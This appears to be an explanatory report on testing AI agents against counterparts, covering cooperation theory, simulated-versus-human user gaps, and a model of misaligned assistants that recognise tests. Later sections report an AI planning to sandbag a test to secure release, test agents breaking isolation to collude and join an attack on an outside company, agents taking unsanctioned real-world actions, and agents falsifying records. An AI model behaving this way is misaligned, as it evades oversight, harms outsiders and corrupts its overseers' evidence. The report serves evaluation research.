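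Tit for tat and the agent that goes by first impressions both score 30, 9 and 30, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. Yet tit for tat never scores below 9 against any opponent, while the other agent can fall to 3 if its opponent cooperates at first and then defects. A dishonest trader makes the same kind of switch by behaving well on small orders and cheating on a large one, so a tester should include opponents that change their behaviour partway through.

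### Training for the worst mixture of teammates

Developers can also train an agent to make v as high as possible. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) does this for agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates. It treats training as a zero-sum game between the agent, which chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary, which chooses how often each training scenario appears. The agent's expected score on any mixture of those scenarios is then at least as high as its score on the worst mixture, and no policy has a higher minimum on the same set.

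This method can fail if there is a partner with whom every policy scores zero, because the adversary can choose that partner every time and the agent learns nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also tried minimising the largest regret, which they define as the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best score any policy could get with that partner. When every policy scores zero with a partner, the regret is also zero, so the adversary has no reason to choose that partner.

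The test for both versions was a three-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The agents trained with nine simple partners, such as tit for tat and a pure defector, and then met 512 randomised partners similar to those nine. The table gives total points, with training partners before the slash and new partners after it.

| What training aimed for | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
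|---|---|---|---|
| Highest floor | 7.69 / 8.34 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 9.00 / 9.00 |
| Smallest worst regret | 8.23 / 7.96 | 2.26 / 2.78 | 3.79 / 4.35 |
| Best average over equally common partners | 8.54 / 8.07 | 2.00 / 2.48 | 4.97 / 5.63 |
| Best score with copies of itself | 7.25 / 6.49 | 0.47 / 0.86 | 10.19 / 9.65 |

The highest floor, 3 points, is the score for defecting in all three rounds against a pure defector, and the agent that achieved it did mostly defect. It had trained against its worst case and met so few cooperative partners that it didn't learn how to respond to them. The regret version's floor was 0.74 points lower, but its largest regret was less than half as large, so it looks like the better choice for most purposes.

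The floor covers only the training scenarios and mixtures of them. Villin and colleagues extend it to partners that are close to a training partner, where the distance ε is the sum of the differences in their action probabilities in any situation. The floor then drops by at most

> ε × (number of rounds)² × (largest payoff) / 2.

The new partners in the experiment were within 0.5 of a training partner, which with two moves means their chance of cooperating differed from that partner's by up to 25 percentage points. The formula allows a drop of 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points, which is more than the floor of 3, so it guarantees nothing. To limit the drop to one point in a ten-round game with the same payoffs, the partners' chance of cooperating would always have to be within 0.2 percentage points of a training partner's.

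In a second experiment, which used the soup-cooking game, Villin and colleagues trained two groups of ten partners the same way from different random starting points, then used one group for training and the other for testing. The agent trained to maximize its floor, or lowest average score, never averaged below 225 points with the training group, but its floor with the test group was 66. That was still about twice the 34 points of an agent trained on an even mixture, so the method clearly helped. But the floor measured with one group of partners was a poor guide to the floor with another group made the same way.

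### Two partners that no policy can satisfy

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) use a small example to show why an agent that learns about each partner as it plays can still fail. The focal agent has two moves and its partner has three. The table shows the focal agent's payoff in each round of a game that never ends.

| Focal agent's move | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
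|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent will meet one of two partners. The "A partner" plays 1 until the agent plays B, then plays 3 forever. The "B partner" plays 2 until the agent plays A, then plays 3 forever.

Always playing A earns 2 a round with the A partner, and always playing B earns the same with the B partner, but no policy earns 2 with both. If the agent opens with A against the B partner, it can recognise the partner from that first round, but the punishment has already started and its long-run average will be 1.

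Choosing at random doesn't avoid this problem. Let x be the probability that the agent plays A forever, and y the probability that it plays B forever. Its long-run average is 1 + x with the A partner and 1 + y with the B partner. Since x + y can't exceed 1, the two averages add up to at most 3, and the best equal result is 1.5 with each. An agent gets this by tossing a coin once to choose between A and B, then playing that choice forever.

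Even an agent that knew both partners' rules in full could do no better, so more training or testing wouldn't help. A tester who sees an agent fail with the B partner therefore shouldn't automatically blame the agent. Comparing its score with the best response to that partner, which earns 2, would suggest a fault, but no policy can match the best response to both partners.

Even a partner that wants to cooperate might punish permanently. Loftin and Oliehoek argue that an agent might reasonably retreat to a safe strategy if its partner doesn't act as expected. A purchasing agent that permanently blocks any seller whose first message looks like a scam would behave similarly.

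### Partners that always forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem is a negative result that holds even when partners cannot punish permanently. Two players repeat a matrix game, which has a fixed table of payoffs, for ever. The focal agent knows the table but not its partner's strategy. The theorem assumes the partner is "open-ended", meaning that whatever has happened so far, if the agent settles on one move for ever, its long-run average payoff is the same as if it had played that move from the start. Early mistakes with such a partner therefore do no lasting damage.

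The theorem is that in some games, for any learning method, someone who knows the method can construct an open-ended partner with which the learner's long-run average payoff stays below what one fixed move would have earned. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at least about 0.06 when each player has three moves and 0.32 when each has ten. It approaches 0.5 as the number of moves grows.

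The proof uses a game in which both players name a number from 1 to 10 and score 1 if they match. The partner starts by naming numbers at random, so the agent scores 0.1 on average whatever it does. The partner's behavior after that depends on how the agent learns.

Some learners eventually settle on one number for good. The partner's designer can work out a round by which the learner will almost certainly have settled, and a number it has at most a one in ten chance of settling on. If that number is 7, the partner plays at random until that round, and from then on names 7 whenever the agent has just named 7. An agent that settled on 7 would eventually score 1 every round. The learner has probably settled on another number, in which case it keeps averaging 0.1 and sees no evidence that 7 would score more.

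Other learners never stop trying new numbers. For these, the designer predicts how long the learner will stay with its current number and has the partner play at random for longer than that before starting to match it. If the learner usually gives each number 100 rounds, the partner might wait 150, and if the learner starts staying longer, the partner waits longer. The learner would eventually earn 1 a round by committing to any number, but it nearly always switches too soon and averages about 0.1.

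A learner might also decide at random whether to settle. The designer then uses whichever of the two partners does more harm, which gives the smaller shortfalls in the theorem.

The theorem doesn't show that such partners are common, or that a single partner defeats every method. Each one is built against a particular learner, as the attackers in the Go experiments were. A computer may also be unable to run such a partner, because when a learner might or might not settle, calculating how long to wait may never finish. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learning program could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer can run.

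### Restrictions that make learning possible

Guarantees are possible again if the partner can't keep lengthening the wait. One way to ensure this is to assume that the partner has bounded memory, meaning it reacts only to the agent's last k moves. Once the agent has repeated a move for k rounds, its earlier moves no longer affect the partner, so a trial much longer than k shows how well that move does against the partner. Tit for tat has a memory of one move. The A and B partners don't have bounded memory, because they remember a single wrong move forever.

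A weaker assumption is that the value of any fixed strategy becomes clear within a set time, whatever has happened earlier in the game. An algorithm from 2003 then guarantees that the agent eventually does as well as the best strategy on its list. It tries each strategy for longer and longer periods and increasingly favours the ones that did well. A later algorithm allows this time to grow during the game, but only more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played (for 10,000 rounds, the fourth root is 10).

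Some ordinary learners break this assumption. Loftin and Oliehoek give the example of fictitious play, a classic method in which a player responds to the average of its partner's past moves. Suppose the agent in the two-partner game plays A for 1,000 rounds with such a partner, then switches to B. The partner keeps responding to A until B has become the more common move, which takes more than 1,000 further rounds. After a million rounds of A, it would take more than a million. The partner would eventually cooperate, but no fixed trial period is always long enough to show it.

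Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that partners adapt for a reason. For example, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if it expects that strategy to earn more than a simpler one. This restriction would exclude many of the strange partners in the proof, but Loftin and Oliehoek leave it to future work to find a learning method with a guarantee under such an assumption.

### Populations that already cooperate

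*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) instead makes an assumption about a whole population. Its example is a hospital whose surgeons can work together at short notice because they share training and conventions. An AI assistant has records of the surgeons working with one another and must help one it hasn't met. Each surgeon has private preferences, so the assistant doesn't know exactly what its partner wants.

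They call a population "socially intelligent" if it meets two conditions with high probability:

- Its members are consistent. Whoever they play, they score nearly as well as the best single move would have scored against the moves their partner actually made.
- Its members are compatible. When two of them meet, they do about as well as in one of the game's best equilibria. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the best ones are those that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

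Consistency alone isn't enough. Suppose a partner's score depends only on the AI's move. In one version of the game, move B gives the partner 4 points and move A gives it 2, and in another the numbers are reversed. The partner's own moves don't affect its score, so they need not reveal which version the two are playing. The AI can only guess, and even with unlimited records the partner averages 1 point a round less than it could have scored.

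Compatibility alone allows secret handshakes. Members might open with a sequence of moves as a challenge and refuse to cooperate with anyone who replies incorrectly. An outsider has to learn the correct replies from the records.

Members that meet both conditions can still use a handshake if it is short enough that they lose little by using it. If a match lasts 1,000 rounds and members tolerate a 1% loss, the handshake can take about ten rounds. With ten possible moves, the AI may then need on the order of 100 million recorded matches to learn it. The same result implies that an AI without any records can't reliably cooperate with such a population, however well-meaning its members are.

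Together, the two conditions make learning easier. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose that the AI imitate a member for only the first s rounds. The AI then picks one of the partner's moves at random, in proportion to how often the partner used it. For the rest of the match, the AI draws its own moves with the frequencies it had used alongside that partner move. Because the partner is consistent, the partner will end up doing nearly as well as if it had played its best response to those frequencies. On average, this is at least as good for the partner as the first s rounds were, and compatibility ensures that those rounds went well if the imitation was good.

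The cost of imperfect imitation depends on the number of recorded matches K and the number of moves N. It is at most

> N^(2(s + 1)) × s × ln K / K,

on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss per round. With three moves and three rounds of imitation, about 3 million recorded matches bring this below 0.1. Using the same formula to imitate a member for an entire 20-round match would call for about 10^24. So the saving is enormous, but 3 million matches is still a lot for a game with three moves, and the number rises steeply with each extra round of imitation.

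The guarantee also applies to the partner's score rather than the AI's own. It limits how much less the partner gets than it would in whichever of the best equilibria is least favourable to it. This suits an assistant, but a company whose agent bargains for a customer would also want a guarantee for the customer.

"Socially intelligent" has a narrower meaning here than it sounds. Tit for tat fails the consistency condition because it earns 3 points a round from a partner that always cooperates, when defecting against those same moves would have earned 5. The only equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so members that defect on each other count as compatible, and an agent with this guarantee could still end up in constant mutual defection.

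### Checking the assumptions

Each of these restrictions is a claim about how counterparts behave after every possible history, so a tester can disprove it with one counterexample but can't confirm it by observation alone.

To check for bounded memory, a tester could reset a counterpart, play two different openings followed by the same k moves, and compare its replies. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the counterpart remembers more than k moves. If they match, it may still react to an untested opening. A counterpart built on a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but that may cover hundreds of rounds, and its owner may keep notes on past dealings. Knowing a limit that large is little help to an agent that expects ten rounds with each counterpart. Loftin and Oliehoek warn that an agent may lack the computing power to use the time limit even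 where one exists.

The tester could check for a fixed trial period by playing one strategy for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, then changing to another and recording how long the payoffs take to settle. With a partner that uses fictitious play, that time would grow with the number of rounds played before the change. But a partner that plays at random for 1,000 rounds and would have started to cooperate in round 1,001 looks no different from one that never cooperates.

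Checking consistency requires knowing the counterpart's goals, which a rival company has good reason to keep its agent from revealing. Checking compatibility requires records of how members of the group deal with one another, and a way to tell who is a member. Surgeons in one hospital have long-established professional norms to keep them compatible, but there is much less reason to expect compatibility among agents recently released by different companies.

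Random sampling partly solves this problem because it can put an upper bound on the share of a population that would fail the checks. But the proof applies only to counterparts that meet the assumption, and the overall claim becomes an average-case one about how common those counterparts are.

An operator can sometimes enforce an assumption instead of checking it. A marketplace that runs all the agents on its own computers could wipe their memory after every deal and limit them to a short menu of offers. This would guarantee that the agents had bounded memory, as long as they had no other way to store information.

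A developer can also put limits on the focal agent that hold whatever strategy the counterpart uses. If a payment system blocks the agent from spending more than $200 a day, no counterpart can talk the agent into spending more through that system. The limit would not stop the agent from lying or giving away its user's address.

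## Whether simulated counterparts stand in for real ones

A payment system that blocks spending above $200 a day works the same way whoever the agent is dealing with, but most other evidence about an agent comes from simulated counterparts and can mislead a developer in two ways. Real counterparts may behave differently from simulated ones, and the agent may behave differently because it recognises the test. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. For example, an agent might spot the test from a fake company name or an empty order history even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a real one.

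### Simulated customers are too easy to deal with

Customer service is a good setting for checking whether simulated counterparts behave like real ones, because language models often play the customer in tests and people can play the same part. Two studies did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a customer with an order or a flight while following company policy. A program checks whether the agent succeeded, mainly by comparing the company's final database with the expected one.

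In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same (GPT-4o, now dated) and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched from the first simulator to the second would see a gain of almost 9 percentage points without changing the agent.

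The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five, so the simulated average is 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated success rate was zero, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap between simulated and real success rates across the six levels, ignoring direction, was 15.1 percentage points.

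Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them, since the simulated rates appear to come from the same five runs used for the sorting. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs by bad luck and landing in the bottom group. New runs with the same simulator would then also do better than 0%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the agent averaged above 60% across all the retail tasks and new runs should have moved towards that average.

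The simulator also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of the time with African American Vernacular English speakers. Differences between the young adults in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

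Simulated customers also brought out different failures than real ones did. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. In most of the failures with people, the customer had caused the problem, for example by misunderstanding the task. A developer who worked only from failures with simulated customers could spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

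Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures of how closely a simulator resembles people. Four of these concern behaviour: the customer's style, how much information it gives at once, how it handles uncertainty and how it reacts to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. For each kind of behaviour, the similarity is

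> 100 × 2 × (the smaller value) / (the simulator's value + the human value).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the similarity is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once, and to try another approach politely where a person might have complained. The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to those models'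 difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

The index's component scores are probably more useful to a developer than the total. GPT-4o scored only 71.2 overall, but it came closer than DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproducing the agent's success rate with people; its average error was 9.6 points, compared with 11.9. The behaviour measures also compare averages, so a simulator could score well without ever producing the rare customer who lies about a delivery, which is the kind of customer someone searching for failures most needs.

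Participants and the scoring program often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. Participants thought it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Participants may have misjudged some outcomes, such as whether a refund went through, but the tasks may also be flawed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Caban also notes that raters can agree perfectly about simulated conversations that don't resemble real ones, so their agreement is not evidence of realism.

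All the participants played a customer from written instructions, and neither study used another company's AI agent as the counterpart. An AI counterpart is easier to imitate in one respect, because a tester can often use the same model. But the tester won't know the counterpart's prompt, tools or goals, and the persona experiments by Ye and colleagues showed how much the prompt alone can matter.

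### What a clean record shows if the agent recognises tests

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use a simple model to show how much depends on test recognition. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never misbehaves, releases it for 10,000 real tasks. Misbehaving here means writing insecure code, but it could equally mean cheating a counterpart. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has aims that misbehaviour would serve. An aligned assistant never misbehaves. Bayes' rule then gives

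After a clean record, the odds that an assistant is misaligned equal the odds before testing multiplied by the chance that a misaligned assistant passes, divided by the chance that an aligned one passes.

If a misaligned assistant misbehaves on a random 1% of all tasks, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. An aligned assistant always passes, so if the two were equally likely before testing, passing lowers the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000.

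A misaligned assistant that can always recognise a test can behave well in 1,000 tests and then misbehave on every real task. It is as certain to pass as an aligned assistant, so passing doesn't help tell the two apart. If they were equally likely before testing, they remain equally likely after 1,000 clean tests, or even a million.

Suppose instead that the company makes tests and real tasks indistinguishable. The assistant must then choose one rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. If it gains 1 from each real task on which it misbehaves and nothing from the others, it will maximise

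> (1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing times what it expects to gain afterwards. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it misbehaves on about 10 real tasks. With 10,000 tests it would still have a 37% chance of passing but would misbehave on only about one. So extra tests don't make the company more likely to catch this assistant, but they do make it behave better.

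Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually can't tell a test from a real task but occasionally sees conclusive evidence. Its best strategy depends on where that evidence appears. If 5% of real tasks contain something that no test does, the assistant can behave well until it sees such a task. It passes every test, however many there are, and misbehaves on about 500 real tasks. With 1,000 tests, this strategy is the best one even if only one real task in 1,000 is recognisable.

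If 99% of tests contain a giveaway and real tasks never do, a task without one is probably real. The assistant can misbehave on some of these tasks and still might pass, because only about 10 of the 1,000 tests lack a giveaway. Its best choice is to misbehave on about 10% of the tasks without one, which again gives it a 37% chance of passing.

The table puts these cases side by side. The figures for partial recognition apply the model to the assumed 5% and 99%.

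| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Misbehaviour in 10,000 real tasks | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves on a random 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Can never tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Recognises 99% of tests | 37% | 1,000 | 27% |
| Recognises 5% of real tasks | 100% | 500 | 50% |
| Can always tell | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

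All five cases assume that the company notices all misbehaviour in the tests. If the assistant can pursue its aims in a way the company can't detect, it will do that instead of behaving well, however realistic the tests are. For example, an agent in a marketplace might give slightly better terms to copies of itself.

The numbers depend heavily on the assistant's assumed aims. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, and it values each real task on which it behaves well even a thousandth as much as one on which it misbehaves, its best choice is never to misbehave. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about such a model as results about reality. The model is more useful for showing that passing 1,000 tests is strong evidence only with a further assumption about whether the agent can tell tests from real tasks.

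An agent's conduct can differ between tests and use without the agent planning it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers who wanted to avoid fast reproduction measured reproduction speed only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly in every episode except those. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent does best against the same simulated opponents could accidentally select for a similar difference in conduct.

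There is less evidence about how well current models recognise tests. When Kovařík and colleagues wrote their paper, in the first half of 2025, models scored above zero on benchmarks of this ability, but not impressively. In one case, Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers in a biology test because high scores would have prevented its release, then guessed that the test was really about its ethics and answered correctly. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the much newer Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its findings on how far an agent believed it was in a fictional test are mixed and provisional. A developer would need to know how often an agent recognises a simulated counterpart, and none of this evidence measures that. An agent could at least learn to use clues such as the constant politeness that Zhou and colleagues found in simulated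 customers.

An agent that recognizes its counterpart as simulated could also behave worse in a test than in use, since it may see less reason for restraint when it thinks nobody real is involved. The test would then overstate the danger. The bigger worry would be an agent that mistakes real use for a test and shows less restraint with real counterparts.

### How release changes the population

Even a simulation that matched today's counterparts perfectly would go out of date, partly because releasing the agent changes the counterparts it meets. Counterparts learn from dealing with it, rivals copy what works, and other customers buy the same agent.

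In an invented example, a developer tests two policies, always defecting and tit for tat, in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Half the counterparts always cooperate and half play tit for tat. Always defecting averages 32 points and tit for tat 30, so the developer releases the agent that always defects. The unconditional cooperators soon switch to tit for tat because they keep losing. Then half of all counterparts become defectors too, because their owners bought the same agent or copied it.

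| Population | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 32 | 30 |
| After the cooperators learn | 14 | 30 |
| After half the counterparts become defectors | 12 | 19.5 |

The released agent's average has fallen by 20 points although its policy hasn't changed, and the policy the developer rejected would now do better. A test against the launch population would not have predicted either result, no matter how many games it included.

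Copies of the focal agent cause problems of their own. They may coordinate unusually well, or they may all wait for another agent to do a job, as in Melting Pot. They also share weaknesses, so if 1,000 customers use the same agent, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Reid and colleagues expect failures in open environments to appear at the scale of whole populations, where no one company can apply most of the controls.

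The population of counterparts can change during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. Some teamed up with exact duplicates working on the same task, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company. Later that month, in a cybersecurity test at AISI, agents took unsanctioned action towards real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Neither test resembled ordinary use, so these incidents don't show how common such behaviour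 would be in ordinary use. But in both tests, agents dealt with counterparts that the testers hadn't chosen. Runs that influence one another also aren't independent, so the usual statistical limits on a failure rate don't apply to them.

### What narrows the gaps and what it costs

The most direct check on realism is to repeat some of the simulated encounters with real counterparts. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. The developer can then report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same.

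Checking simulators against real people takes many participants. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups and expected each person to need 35 to 40 minutes, or roughly 200 hours in total to test one agent on 18 tasks. Small checks are also imprecise. By Hoeffding's bound, an average over 100 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of 12 points, so it could only just detect the 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulator in the larger study.

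Adding more simulators costs much less than running real tests but may not help. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and physical tests of smart-home systems. All 240 lighting trials passed in one simulator, but a camera caught 42 in which the light was briefly in the wrong state. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case they both covered, so only the physical check exposed the failures. The failures were fairly predictable, though. Zhan and colleagues used calibration trials to estimate the risk of failure for an arrangement they had not yet measured physically, and their forecasts beat a simpler baseline in all eleven held-out sessions. The main calibration took 586 trials on a few household devices, some physical and some virtual, and changes in daylight ruined some sessions. Unlike lights, counterparts may try to exploit the system being tested,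 so similar forecasts for them would probably need updating more often.

Changing the simulator's prompt is easy, but the results so far are mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest gaps by telling simulated customers to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings about people, some of its habits became more human, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

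To check simulated AI counterparts against real ones, a developer needs other companies to cooperate. A marketplace with agreed rules could require its members to take part in joint tests or share records of past deals. On the open internet nobody can require this, so the developer has only the records of its own agent's dealings, which it can't collect until the agent is in use.

To make tests harder to distinguish from real use, a developer can build them from real records, including typing errors and irrelevant messages, though this sacrifices some of customers' privacy. The developer can also restrict real use until it resembles the tests, for example by allowing only a short menu of offers. This makes the agent less useful, but it may be easier than making every test look real. Kovařík and colleagues expect more capable AI to help both create realistic tests and recognise them, and say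 it's unclear which will improve faster.

Realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. AISI gave its agents access to the live internet to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. This also let the agents reach real people. AISI now plans to allow such access only where evaluators can justify it, and to control it more tightly. Tighter controls may make it easier for agents to recognise a test.

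Staged release, in which a company starts with a few customers and expands if nothing goes wrong, tests the system with real counterparts and real stakes. Its main drawback is that customers bear the failures. If one deal in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a first stage of 1,000 deals has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A stage of 30,000 deals has about a 95% chance, but customers will suffer three such failures on average. Low spending limits in the early stages reduce the loss from each failure, but they also give exploiters less reason to try.

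An early stage of release also reveals little about how an agent would behave in a market full of its copies, because the copies will rarely meet while there are few of them. An agent that can tell how widely its developer has released it could wait until it is widespread before changing its behavior. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them, because the manufacturer had programmed the change to take effect months after an update.

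Some problems will therefore appear only after full release, and monitoring will have to catch them. Suppose one counterpart in 10,000 knows a trick at launch and the number who know it doubles every three days. After 15 days, 0.3% know it, which a company could easily overlook. After 30 days, 10% do. A monthly review would come too late, and daily reviewers would have to spot a handful of odd deals among thousands of normal ones.

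The 2026 incidents give some idea of how hard that is. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but its general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Any company could do the same for its own agent, though this would cause delays and wrongly block some deals.

Investigating afterwards is also expensive. METR's inquiry took three researchers a total of six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in model usage credits. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts. A company that monitors its agent should therefore keep some records that the agent can't alter, such as the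 bank's own list of payments.
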